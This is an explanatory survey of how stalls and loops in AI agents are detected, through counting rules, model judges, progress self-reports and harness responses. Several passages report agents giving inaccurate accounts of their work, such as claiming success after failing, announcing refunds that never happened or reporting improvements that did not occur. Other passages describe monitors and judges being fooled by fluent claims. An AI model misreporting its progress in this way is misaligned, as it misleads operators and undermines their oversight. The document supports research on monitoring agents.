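The detectors worked as follows:

- *Call frequency* counts how often each component calls each other component. It flags a run if any count exceeds the run's average by 1.4 standard deviations.
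- *Call sequences* puts the calls in order of time and counts every sequence of at least three. It flags a run if any sequence is unusually frequent for that run.
- *Similar outputs* compares the embeddings of outputs that went back to the same component, and flags a run if any two have a similarity above 0.85.
- *Combined* looks for a frequent sequence, and then flags the run only if the outputs are also similar.

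The table gives each detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct, and its *F1 score*, which combines precision *P* with the share *R* of bad cycles found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Detector | Bad cycles found, of 57 | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call frequency | 25 | 525 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Similar outputs | 52 | 267 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Call sequences | 50 | about 114 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
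| Combined | 49 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 96% of the runs correctly. Only the combined detector is more accurate than that.

The call-frequency rule fails partly because it compares each count with others from the same run. Suppose a healthy run uses two connections once each and a third twice. The average is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the threshold, set 1.4 standard deviations above the average, is 1.99 and the rule flags the run. If a looping agent uses two connections 100 times each, both counts equal the average and the rule doesn't flag it. Raising the multiplier from 1.4 to 1.5 clears the healthy run. In the study, the same change reduced false alarms from 525 to 367.

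The similar-outputs detector raised most of its false alarms over stock prices. One tool returned long lists of daily prices, and the lists for two companies had very similar embeddings even when the prices differed substantially. The lists share the same layout, and often the same dates, which may be what the embedding mostly captures. An agent that fetched both lists to compare the companies was making progress, but its outputs looked repetitive. Test reports could cause the same problem for a coding agent, since the reports for a failed repair and a successful one may differ by a single word.

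Combining the detectors works because their false alarms come from different kinds of runs. A frequent sequence of calls or a pair of similar outputs is often harmless, but a run with both is much more likely to be stuck. The combined detector finds nearly as many bad cycles as either detector alone, with far fewer false alarms.

The score of 0.72 is probably optimistic, though. George and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on the labelled runs and reported the best results on those same runs, even though they call their method unsupervised. They didn't test the chosen thresholds on new data or on another application. Precision also depends on how common loops are. In this study, 3.6% of runs were bad cycles and the combined detector wrongly flagged about 2% of healthy runs. If only 1% of runs were bad cycles and the detector worked equally well, about 70% of its alarms would be false.

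### Sending suspicious cases to a judge

A language model can judge from an agent's recent steps whether repetition is useful. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, runs such a judge after simpler checks for identical calls. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) reports that the judge was flagging legitimate batch work as loops, such as adding the same header to many files.

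One cause was that the judge received only the recent turns, not the user's request, so it couldn't tell deliberate batch work from a loop. It also wasn't told to compare the arguments of repeated calls, so it treated edits to different files as repetition. The revised version gives the judge the user's request and tells it to check file paths, line numbers and contents. It also waits until turn 40 instead of turn 30 before its first check, and normally leaves ten turns between checks instead of three.

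Giving the judge the user's request should reduce false alarms, but the detector then depends on the task and no longer measures progress from the record of actions and observations alone. According to an automated review of the change, text in the request could also manipulate the judge.

### TokenEconomizer

*TokenEconomizer* combines rules, a limit based on run length and a judge. Its developers first studied 60 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on tasks from six software projects. The agent met the same error more than once in 45 of the runs. A rule that stopped every run at its first repeated error would have stopped 9 of the 10 failed runs, but also 36 of the 50 successful ones (72%).

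Ignoring repetition would also be expensive. About half of all spending came after the first repeated error, although more than half of that money went to runs that later succeeded. The 10 failed runs accounted for 32% of total spending.

The system therefore uses repetition only to decide when to look more closely. After each tool call, a rule checks for repeated errors, a high density of errors, or a run that has exceeded its length budget. The budget for a task is

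$$B=1.25\times Q_{90},$$

where $Q_{90}$ is the 90th percentile of the number of turns in earlier successful runs on the same project. For example, if 90% of those runs took 24 turns or fewer, the budget is 30 turns. The budget requires someone to have recorded which earlier runs succeeded. In the experiments, the benchmark's grader supplied this.

When the rule fires, a judge reads a summary of the last 24 actions and running totals, such as the number of errors and edited files. It doesn't receive the task or the contents of any file. If the judge is at least 70% confident that the agent is stuck, the system sends the agent a message that describes the repetition and suggests a different approach. The system ends the run if the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck. Each time the judge finds that the agent is making progress, the wait before the next check gets longer.

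There is also a forced stop that the judge can't overrule. It applies once a run reaches 2.5 times its budget, provided three conditions hold:

1. The agent has edited one file at least four times, or has edited at least three files.
2. It has received at least six outputs with errors.
3. At least 20% of its failing outputs repeat an earlier error.

The researchers tested the full system on 277 tasks with five combinations of agent and model. Average cost fell by between 18.4% and 30.9%. The success rate rose in four combinations and fell by one percentage point in the fifth. But the system also saves money in two ways unrelated to loops, by giving the agent short facts about the project, such as how to run the tests, and by removing tools the agent doesn't use. The table shows the effect of each part alone in Claude Code with two of Anthropic's models.

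| Version | Sonnet 5: cost | Sonnet 5: success | Opus 4.8: cost | Opus 4.8: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | – | 74.7% | – | 74.0% |
| Loop guard only | −7.1% | 76.2% | −5.4% | 72.6% |
| Project facts only | −11.8% | 77.3% | −14.3% | 74.2% |
| Tool removal only | −13.2% | 74.3% | −17.7% | 73.5% |
| All three | −23.6% | 76.0% | −30.9% | 73.0% |

The loop guard saves the least in both columns, and its effect on success is unclear, since success rose with one model and fell with the other. It rarely intervenes, redirecting about one task in ten and stopping fewer than one in twenty.

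The table doesn't show how much the guard contributes to the full system, because the researchers ran each part alone and all three together, but not the full system without the guard. The separate savings add up to 32.1% for Sonnet and 37.4% for Opus, more than the full system saved, so the parts seem to overlap. The researchers also didn't test the rule, the length budget and the judge separately, so the results don't show whether the judge is worth its cost.

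### Run length

Run length is the crudest signal because it ignores what the agent did, but it is still somewhat informative. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six web agents on 300 tasks across 136 websites. For three of the agents, failed runs had nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mainly because the agents repeated actions or met unexpected pop-up windows.

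Some of this gap probably comes from task difficulty. The researchers classed a task as easy if a person needed at most five steps, and as hard if a person needed at least eleven. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Hard tasks therefore take more steps even when an agent does everything right, and agents fail at them more often.

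Comparing agents by how many steps they take can also be misleading. OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, while the other agents took about as many as a person. But Operator had the highest success rate, 61.3%, because it explored websites more thoroughly.

Typical run lengths also vary between projects. In the runs *TokenEconomizer* analyzes, failures on the plotting library Matplotlib averaged 45 turns and successes 20. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, the averages were 36 and 31. A limit of 33 turns falls between the two averages in both projects, but it would stop many successful Sphinx runs, so the system sets a separate budget for each project.

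Measuring run length does not detect agents that give up early. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the smallest model's success rate on a set of command-line tasks fell from 13.5% to 3.4% when it had only a command line instead of a full set of tools. The average run fell from 71 turns to 15. In 66% of the runs with only a command line, the model called tools that were no longer available and the run ended.

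A limit on length is still useful because it works however the agent fails. Hou and colleagues found 68 confirmed cases of possible endless loops in 6,549 agent projects, and none had a strong limit on the repeated path. In one project, the program repeatedly requested a plan from a model until it received one it could parse. This loop was in the program around the model and involved no tool calls, so a detector that compares tool calls would have missed it.

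### Warning signs before a loop begins

All these checks trigger only after an agent has repeated itself or run too long. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for an earlier sign in the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. They measured *action entropy*, which is high when the model gives similar probabilities to many ways of writing its next action and low when it strongly favors one. In runs that ended in a loop, action entropy drifted away from its usual level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

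The Mann–Whitney U test can detect a downward drift in entropy by comparing recent values with values from runs that didn't loop. It pairs every recent value with every reference value and counts how often the recent one is lower. With 20 recent values and 100 reference values there are 2,000 pairs, and the recent value should be lower in about half of them if nothing has changed. A count of 1,900 would be a strong warning. But the test assumes that the values are independent, and the entropies of neighbouring turns in one run probably aren't, so a brief dip may look more significant than it is.

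The researchers then acted on these warnings by making the model's choices more random or summarising its context. The table shows the share of runs that looped.

| Model | No action | More randomness | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Both methods helped, but most loops remained. Randomness by itself makes exact repetition less likely, so a lower loop rate doesn't prove that the agents were making more progress. Duan and colleagues prefer summaries for strong models because summaries preserve accuracy better.

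Low entropy does not always indicate a loop, because productive repetition is also very predictable. The method requires reference runs and access to the model's probabilities, which an operator may not have.

### Loops that leave nothing to match

Most of these detectors can miss a loop when incidental details change between repetitions. OpenRouter warns that its detector misses loops in which each call includes a new timestamp or random value. Developers can fix this by choosing which fields to compare for each tool, but they have to know which ones matter. OpenHands includes the model's written thought when it compares actions, so it may miss an agent that repeats a command but explains it differently each time.

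Reworded searches are especially hard to judge. DeepEval never penalises a search with different words, because refining a search is often right. Its text comparison catches outputs that share most of their wording, but can miss the same idea in new words. Embeddings would catch more of these cases, but would also raise false alarms like those over stock prices.

Removing exact repetition can also leave a less visible kind of loop. Lazaridis and colleagues altered small parts of the Gemma models to reduce repeated text. When they then let the two larger models write for longer, the remaining failures shifted towards what they call *doom looping*, in which a model keeps revising and rephrasing a fact it can't recall. Their detector checks for identical text, so it can miss these loops.

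The hardest case is an agent that tries one wrong approach after another. Suppose the agent with the date-handling bug upgrades a package, changes the time zone, rewrites the parser and then replaces the date library, and each attempt produces a different error. No call or result repeats, and the outputs may not even be similar. *TokenEconomizer*'s judge counts changing failures as progress, so it would probably let the agent continue. A warning to try something different could even cause this behaviour, turning a detectable loop into a stall that the detector misses. A fixed limit on length would eventually stop the agent, but it would also stop an agent whose next attempt was going to work.

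## Asking a model whether progress is being made

Whether a series of different errors is progress depends on what the errors mean, which a counting rule can't take into account. A language model may be able to, because it can read the errors, the code and the user's request. The agent can report its own progress, or a second model can judge it from the record. A self-report takes almost no extra computation, but the agent is then grading its own work. A second model avoids this problem, but it often has little evidence beyond what the agent wrote.

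Many systems already rely on self-reports. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined 17 agent frameworks, chosen for coverage rather than at random. In 13 of them, a signal from the model normally decides whether the run continues. Some stop when the model writes a set phrase meaning that the task is done, and others stop when it replies without calling a tool. OpenHands records a reply without a tool call as "finished", so a run that ends this way halfway through the task gets the same label as a completed one.

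### Comparing reports with the true stage

To test such reports, Wang and colleagues added one instruction to τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. In its telecom tasks, an agent helps a simulated customer with phone problems. Each message to the customer had to end with one of four tags:

- *Needs info*: the agent is still gathering information.
- *Ready*: the agent is about to act, but nothing has changed yet.
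- *Under way*: something has changed, but the task isn't finished.
- *Completed*: nothing remains to be done.

To determine the correct tag for each message without reading the agent's own tag, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment. They then checked whether the environment had changed and whether it met the benchmark's conditions for success. The environment's state doesn't show which of the first two tags is correct, so they accepted either one before the first change.

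Of eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, four mostly left the tag out, and the other seven included it at least 93% of the time. The table shows how often the tag was correct for five of those seven and for Claude Opus 5, which ran most of the tasks.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
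| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not reported | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

In the middle of a task, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 picked the right tag less than a quarter of the time, which is worse than choosing among the four tags at random. For the five models least accurate mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the task had already passed, and the rest marked the task complete too early. Reports also became less accurate as the work went on. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy dropped from 30.5% in the first fifth of the middle stage to 5.1% in the last fifth. An operator reading these tags would often have concluded that an agent halfway through a repair had not started.

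The newer models made the opposite mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were mostly right mid-task but recognised completion only about half to two thirds of the time, and when they were wrong at that stage, they always chose the tag for an earlier stage. Some of these errors look like reasonable caution, since reporting completion late may waste a few turns but reporting it early can leave the work undone. In 42 messages from tasks that don't end with a transfer to a human, the benchmark already counted the task as complete, but GPT-6 Astra never reported completion before the customer had indicated that the problem was solved.

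The scores for the two most recent OpenAI models also depend on how strictly the parser reads the tags. GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, and the original parser rejected every one, so the model scored 0% at all three stages. The table shows the scores after the researchers removed the wrapper. With the strict parser, a harness would have received no valid reports from GPT-6 Astra, even though the model was always right mid-task.

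### Missing reports and wrong ones

Real conversations don't reach every stage equally often, so Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. Each script fixes everything up to a chosen point, and the model writes only the next turn. In one example, the user has asked the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting but hasn't notified anyone, so it should now report that the task is under way. It can fail by calling the next tool without reporting, leaving out the report, breaking the format or naming the wrong stage.

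In the main test, six of the seven models reported correctly less often before the task was complete than at completion, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the widest gap. It was right 97.9% of the time when the task was done but only 2.9% of the time after the first of two steps.

Few of these failures involved a wrong stage. In a repeat of the test, the researchers broke down the results at the two points where the agent had an action to take. The agent called a tool instead of reporting in 48.1% of cases, left out the report in 25.4%, used the wrong format in 10.7% and reported correctly in 11.4%. That leaves about 4% for everything else, including wrong stages. An agent that calls the next tool has broken the reporting rule but may well be advancing the task. A low StageIF score is therefore a reason not to depend on the reports, but weak evidence that the model has misjudged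 its progress.

Telling the model the true stage hardly helped, which supports this reading. For the six models with a clear gap, the most optimistic estimate was that this information closed a sixth of the gap. A reminder at the end of the prompt cut missing reports from 25.4% to 16.6%, but tool calls in place of reports stayed at about half. For four models with switchable reasoning, turning it on changed accuracy before completion by −12.5 to +7.5 points.

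The researchers also tried asking for the stage as a separate question. In one set of 2,654 requests, the models answered correctly 98.1% of the time, but the right answer was always "needs info", so a model that gave only that answer would have scored 100%. In another set, the researchers asked again after the models had reported completion too early, and all 820 answers repeated the mistake. A direct question can therefore recover a missing report, but there is no sign that it corrects a wrong one.

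### Reports that change while the task stands still

A good progress report should change only when the state of the task changes. Wang and colleagues tested this by stopping the script after the first of two steps and changing what the agent could do next. In one version, the agent had the tool for the second step and was responsible for using it. In the other, the agent didn't have the tool, and a message assigned the step to another system. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% of responses in the first version to 64.4% in the second, although the task was equally unfinished in both.

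The researchers point out that the models may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for them to do. In a follow-up with eight models, each of the two changes raised false reports of completion when tested separately. This is a serious weakness in a stall alarm, because an agent that loses a tool it needs has stalled and is then more likely to report that the work is finished.

Relying on reports to control a run can also prevent the agent from finishing. In simulated runs with eight models, agents completed 40.8% of tasks when the harness required a stage tag in every message. They completed 53.8% when the harness ignored tags and handed control to the user whenever the agent wrote a message without calling a tool. The comparison isn't exact, because only the first setup included the reporting instructions. Missing tags ended 22.7% of the runs in that setup, while false claims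 of completion ended 1.6%. In a third setup, the harness determined the stage from the environment and prompted the agent to continue if work remained. Agents then completed 81.1% of tasks, though this setup also changed the messages they received.

### What a claim of completion is worth

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) studied self-reports from an agent that controls a desktop computer. The agent used Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in programs such as spreadsheets and web browsers. It claimed to have finished 331 of them, and 267 of those claims (80.7%) were correct. But it succeeded on 80.3% of all tasks, so a claim of success barely changed the odds that it had succeeded.

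The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failed runs, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. In about 9,100 calls, it never used the tool it had for declaring failure. Claims made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for claims made after more than fifty. Since nearly every run ended with a claim, this decline mostly reflects the higher failure rate of long runs.

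A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, gave more informative reports. Its claims of completion were wrong more often than the stronger agent's, but 44.9% of them were correct, while it solved 31.3% of the same tasks overall. A task was therefore more likely to have been solved if the agent claimed to have completed it. The agent also declared failure 142 times.

The stronger agent often expressed doubts in its reasoning that it left out of its final report. In one failed run, it wrote "I've been going in circles" before declaring the task done. Such phrases appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Their frequency predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly worse than the number of tokens the agent wrote, which had an AUROC of 0.80.

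CURA itself is a monitor that asks the agent nothing. At each step it combines six measurements into a risk score $S_t$. They include these phrases, the tokens written, visitation entropy, and how much the screen differs from earlier ones. It then keeps a running total,

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+S_t-0.5),$$

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A brief scare fades because the total falls whenever $S_t$ is below 0.5, while persistent trouble accumulates. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, the monitor caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and flagged 6.6% of successes. It caught none of the failures in the media player and the document editor, where the agent usually made a quick mistake and confidently declared success.

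Kumar and colleagues also reviewed 15 long runs by hand and compared their verdicts with a statistical rule for loops. The rule reports a loop if three conditions hold:

1. The same sequence of three actions occurs at least three times.
2. These occurrences span more than 40 steps.
3. At most 8 of the last 20 actions are new.

The rule agreed with the reviewers on 12 of the 15 runs. With so few runs, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. It wrongly flagged legitimate repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating a sequence. The researchers conclude that a practical loop breaker needs evidence of progress, such as a milestone reached or a change in a file.

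### Training a small model to spot stalls

A second model can judge the run instead. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, trained a small language model to recognise when a desktop agent is stuck. They had GPT-5.2 go through each of 300 recorded runs five times and mark the steps where the agent repeated itself, fell into an error loop or made no meaningful progress for several steps. They labelled a step as stuck if GPT-5.2 marked it in at least three passes and as healthy if it marked it in none, and discarded the rest.

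They then trained ModernBERT, a model with 149 million parameters, to reproduce these labels from the agent's written reasoning and actions over the last six steps, without access to the task or the screen. On data held back from training, it matched the labels 93.9% of the time, with an F1 score of 91.5%. A further pass by GPT-5.2 matched the labels 96.5% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, not with people or with what happened in the environment. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels productive repetition as a stall, the small model is scored as correct for giving the same label. The figures probably also overstate how well the small model performs, because the researchers discarded the ambiguous steps and chose the version of the model that scored best on the test data.

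The main advantage is that such a small model is cheap enough to check every step. Wei and colleagues let a cheap agent do the work and switched to a stronger one when the detector fired or the cheap agent failed a check at a milestone.

| Agent on OSWorld | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B (cheap) | 43.3% | $0.022 |
| Kimi K2.5 (strong) | 60.1% | $0.132 |
| Both, strong model called at regular intervals | 55.1% | $0.07 |
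| Both, strong model called by the monitors | 58.2% | $0.051 |

The combination solved nearly as many tasks as the strong model for less than half the price. The detector can be useful even if some of its labels are wrong, because a false alarm here only adds the cost of some unnecessary help.

### Asking a large model to judge each step

Prompting a large model to judge progress requires no training, but the wording of the prompt determines what counts as progress. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 gives each turn a stagnation score from 0 to 1. A "completely new direction" scores 0, the best possible result, so an agent that tries one wrong approach after another would score very well. TokenEconomizer's judge has the same weakness.

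*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares large models as judges with people. The researchers divided 305 desktop tasks into about nine subgoals each, and annotators marked whether each step of a run advanced a subgoal and whether it completed one. The table shows how closely a second person and two OpenAI models at their highest reasoning setting matched these labels. Scores are F1 averaged over "yes" and "no" answers.

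| Judge | Did the step make progress? | Did it complete the subgoal? | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 94.1 | 97.6 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.7 | 94.3 | about $0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 93.3 | about $0.05 |

Both models were nearly as good as a person at recognising a finished subgoal, but much worse at recognising progress towards one. The researchers suggest that this is because progress is more subjective. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge can reasonably answer either way. Still, two people usually agreed, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the models' lower scores. The judges also had a list of subgoals, which an operator with a new task would have to write first.

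### How a fluent account persuades a judge

A judge that reads only the agent's text can repeat the agent's mistakes. In one run that Wei and colleagues' detector is meant to catch, the agent repeatedly writes that it has been clicking on the same spreadsheet cell without success. A more confident agent might escape detection by describing the same clicks as careful preparation.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that model judges rated failed customer-service runs from τ²-bench as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. Five models also had to distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent falsely claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that the database showed had never happened. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached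 about 0.83 on new tasks, but it needed labelled examples and fell to about 0.69 when moved between airline and retail service.

The judges were still unreliable on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where they saw only a list of the agent's calls and none of its words. They tended to treat long, complicated sequences as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read data. The best AUROC was 0.54, from GPT-4o with a warning that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change. The judges were all models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

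### Giving the judge something to check

Seeing the actual work doesn't always let a model judge progress correctly either. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a website to attract more sign-ups, and measured the result with simulated visitors whom the agent couldn't reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups didn't rise in 56% of them. A stronger model then judged each round from the complete files and the latest changes. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the changes it accepted had reduced sign-ups.

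The simulated visitors followed a formula based on features such as page size and the number of steps in the form. A judge can't deduce the formula's weights from the page, so the experiment may exaggerate how badly judges do with real visitors, though real visitors are also hard to predict. When Park and Choi switched to a task where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge stopped accepting false progress, which suggests that the quality of the evidence mattered more than that of the judge.

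A harness can therefore improve a judgement by collecting evidence itself. For the agent with the date-handling bug, it could run the failing test and give the judge the result, along with the files before and after the latest changes. Wei and colleagues do something similar at milestones, using a strong model to compare screenshots from before and after the work. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge with only one screenshot did no better than chance at predicting failure, though that is a different question from whether the agent is making progress.

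An agent may also report more accurately when someone else can see the state. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the customer could check the phone, false claims of success made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% in airline service and 48% in retail. But this is only one setting, with 15 false claims, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

Checking the state is harder when progress means learning something, such as when the agent rules out four of five files. To confirm that, the judge would have to read the four files itself, which could take as much work as the agent's search.

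## Using stall alarms in running systems

Checking an agent's work can take as much effort as doing it, so operators usually rely on alarms that take less effort but that they know are imperfect. How much an alarm's errors matter depends on how the alarm is used. An evaluator may only count the alarms, while a harness may end the run, send the agent a reminder, bring in a stronger model or replace the agent's next action.

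### Counting stalls in an evaluation

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted stalls in the logs of two open-source models, which it calls Model E and Model F. Government AI institutes had run the models on 79 hacking challenges in a set called Intercode and 40 in a much harder set called Cybench. In each challenge, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text.

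One rule flags a run that contains three identical tool calls in a row. The other compares the agent's written reasoning on consecutive turns. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in two such passages, their overlap is

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number of words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. The rule flags a run if the overlap exceeds 0.75. The success rates in the table come from runs at a somewhat higher temperature than the other figures.

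| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with three identical calls in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with repeated reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |
| Success on Intercode | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Success on Cybench | 10.5% | 8.2% |

Model E stalled far more often by both rules, but it solved more challenges in both sets. Model F avoided some loops by giving up, which ends a run before it can repeat much. Ranking the two models by stall rate would probably have put them in the wrong order.

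Repetition was more informative within a single model. On the Intercode challenges where Model E made many duplicate tool calls, its average score was often close to zero. But both models repeated themselves more on hard challenges, so difficulty may explain part of the link between repetition and low scores.

Both rules can flag runs that are making progress. In one of the loops that Seah and colleagues cite, the agent submitted the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. If each command took it one place further north, it was advancing, just as Direct does when it moves right four times. The reasoning rule can flag an agent that is reading steadily through a long file. The agent might write "I will now read lines 100 to 200 of the file" and then "I will now read lines 200 to 300 of the file". These sentences share 10 of their 12 distinct words, an overlap of 0.83, which is enough to trigger the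 rule.

An agent can also be stuck because the environment is broken. In another example, the agent twice wrote the same thought, that it was giving up because the system didn't respond to its tool calls. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as timeouts and missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one challenge named a file that didn't exist, which made 4 of 10 attempts fail. In an evaluation, alarms may therefore be most useful for choosing which logs a person should read.

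### Ending the run

Ending a run early saves the compute the agent would have used. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) needed a rule for ending runs in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* because they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark, and allowed up to 999 answer submissions.

Their *repetition guard* checks the run after each submission. If the agent has submitted at least three answers in a row without using another tool, a small language model judges whether the answers all mean the same thing. If they do, the guard ends the run. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the guard compares all the answers in the run, even if the agent did calculations in between.

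The agents worked under two conditions. In one, they learnt only that the system had saved their answer. In the other, they learnt whether it was right, and a correct answer ended the run. The table shows how runs ended. Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many subjects, HealthBench has medical conversations, SWE-Bench Pro has software repairs, and TerminalBench has command-line tasks.

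| Benchmark | No feedback: ended by guard | Feedback: ended by guard | Feedback: ended by correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 30.3% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| HealthBench | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 31.0% | 68.7% |
| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 21.0% | 65.8% |

Without feedback, the guard can't distinguish an agent that has finished from one that is stuck, because both keep submitting the same answer. The last column suggests that in many of the runs the guard ended, the agent had already finished. HealthBench is an exception only because it awards partial marks and no agent earned full marks.

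Stopping early can bias a capability score, and the direction of the bias depends on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues mainly score a run by its best submission. Under that rule, stopping can't raise a score, but it lowers the score of any agent that would have given the same wrong answer three times and then found the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the improvement from repeated attempts. If the last submission counted instead, stopping could raise a score, since models on HealthBench often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

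The guard also affects what a flat curve means. On HealthBench, raising the budget from about 16,000 tokens to 10 million improved scores by only 0.3 points. But in the runs without feedback, the guard stopped every agent before it had used its 10 million tokens. The result shows that agents gained little before the guard stopped them, but not that more work wouldn't have helped. The researchers warn that limits in a test can produce such plateaus.

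They also point out that the judge may recognise equivalent answers better on some benchmarks than on others, which would make the guard's strictness vary. It could also vary between models, because an agent that rewords its answer each time might get more attempts than one that repeats it exactly.

### Sending a reminder

A harness can respond to a stall alarm by sending the agent a message, so that a false alarm doesn't end a healthy run. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a coding-agent harness that detects repeated failing commands, repeated errors, and rereading without an edit. When it detects one of these patterns, it sends the model a message that identifies the pattern and instructs the model to do something different.

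The main test used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a context window of 20,480 tokens and a 480-second limit. With the harness, repairs made an average of 49% of the required tests pass, up from 28% without it, and the model solved 72 of the 169 tasks instead of 43. The harness also helped three other models, raising their combined total from 70 to 132 solved tasks across their runs on the same 169 tasks.

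It is unclear how much the reminders contributed, because the harness also shortened old tool results as the context window filled. The ordinary version kept its full history and had to stop when the window was full. It took 3,280 turns across all tasks, while the version with shortening and reminders took 6,517. The harness shortened results in 140 of the 169 runs but responded to stalls in only 31.

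A second test gave the same model a window of 262,144 tokens, which very few runs filled. The ordinary version solved 102 tasks and the other version solved 101. If reminders alone had rescued many runs, some of the advantage should have remained. A small effect is still possible, since each version attempted each task only once. The results are compatible with the other version doing between 5.9 percentage points worse and 4.7 better than the ordinary one. Lewis proposes testing the stall responses separately while keeping everything else fixed.

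*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tests reminders more directly, using small models that control a desktop computer on 361 tasks from OSWorld. In one version, the agent's own model reviewed its recent steps for repetition and, if it found any, added an instruction to change approach to the next prompt. Success rose from 35.3% to 37.0%. After receiving this instruction, the agent repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. In one run it kept failing to turn on a switch, and its written reflection only restated what it was already trying to do.

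Lee and Choi argue that small models often can't turn advice into a different action. Larger models may do better, but a reminder helps only if the agent can think of something else to try.

### Calling a stronger model

A harness can also let another model take over for a few steps. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for agents controlled by Jev, a *decision model* that picks an action from a list without writing out its reasoning. Jev is fast and cheap, but it often gets stuck.

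They first examined how often Jev repeated itself when it worked alone. Each run could last up to 100 actions, and it counted as repetitive if the agent took the same action in the same observed state at least three times. ALFWorld is the text-based household that Dupty and colleagues used. In MapReader the agent navigates and fetches things, and in the cooking game it prepares ingredients.

| | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
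|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 134 | 100 | 100 |
| Repetitive runs | 44 | 64 | 51 |
| Repetitive runs that failed | 30 | 61 | 44 |
| All failed runs | 30 | 61 | 46 |

An alarm based on repetition would have flagged 135 of the 137 failed runs and 24 of the 197 successful ones. Part of this accuracy comes from the setting. Jev chooses from a short list of permitted actions, and most failed runs continued for all 100 steps, which left plenty of time for repetition. An agent that can write any command has many more ways to fail without repeating itself.

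If Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same state, the harness, LoopRoute, discards the proposal. A language model then chooses up to two actions before Jev resumes control. The table compares success rates when the language model is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the second row, the harness instead replaces a repeated action with Jev's next choice and calls no other model.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MapReader | Cooking |
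|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 77.6% | 39% | 54% |
| Jev, with repeats replaced by its next choice | 88.8% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev, with DeepSeek's help after repeats | 94.8% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek | 94.0% | 98% | 92% |

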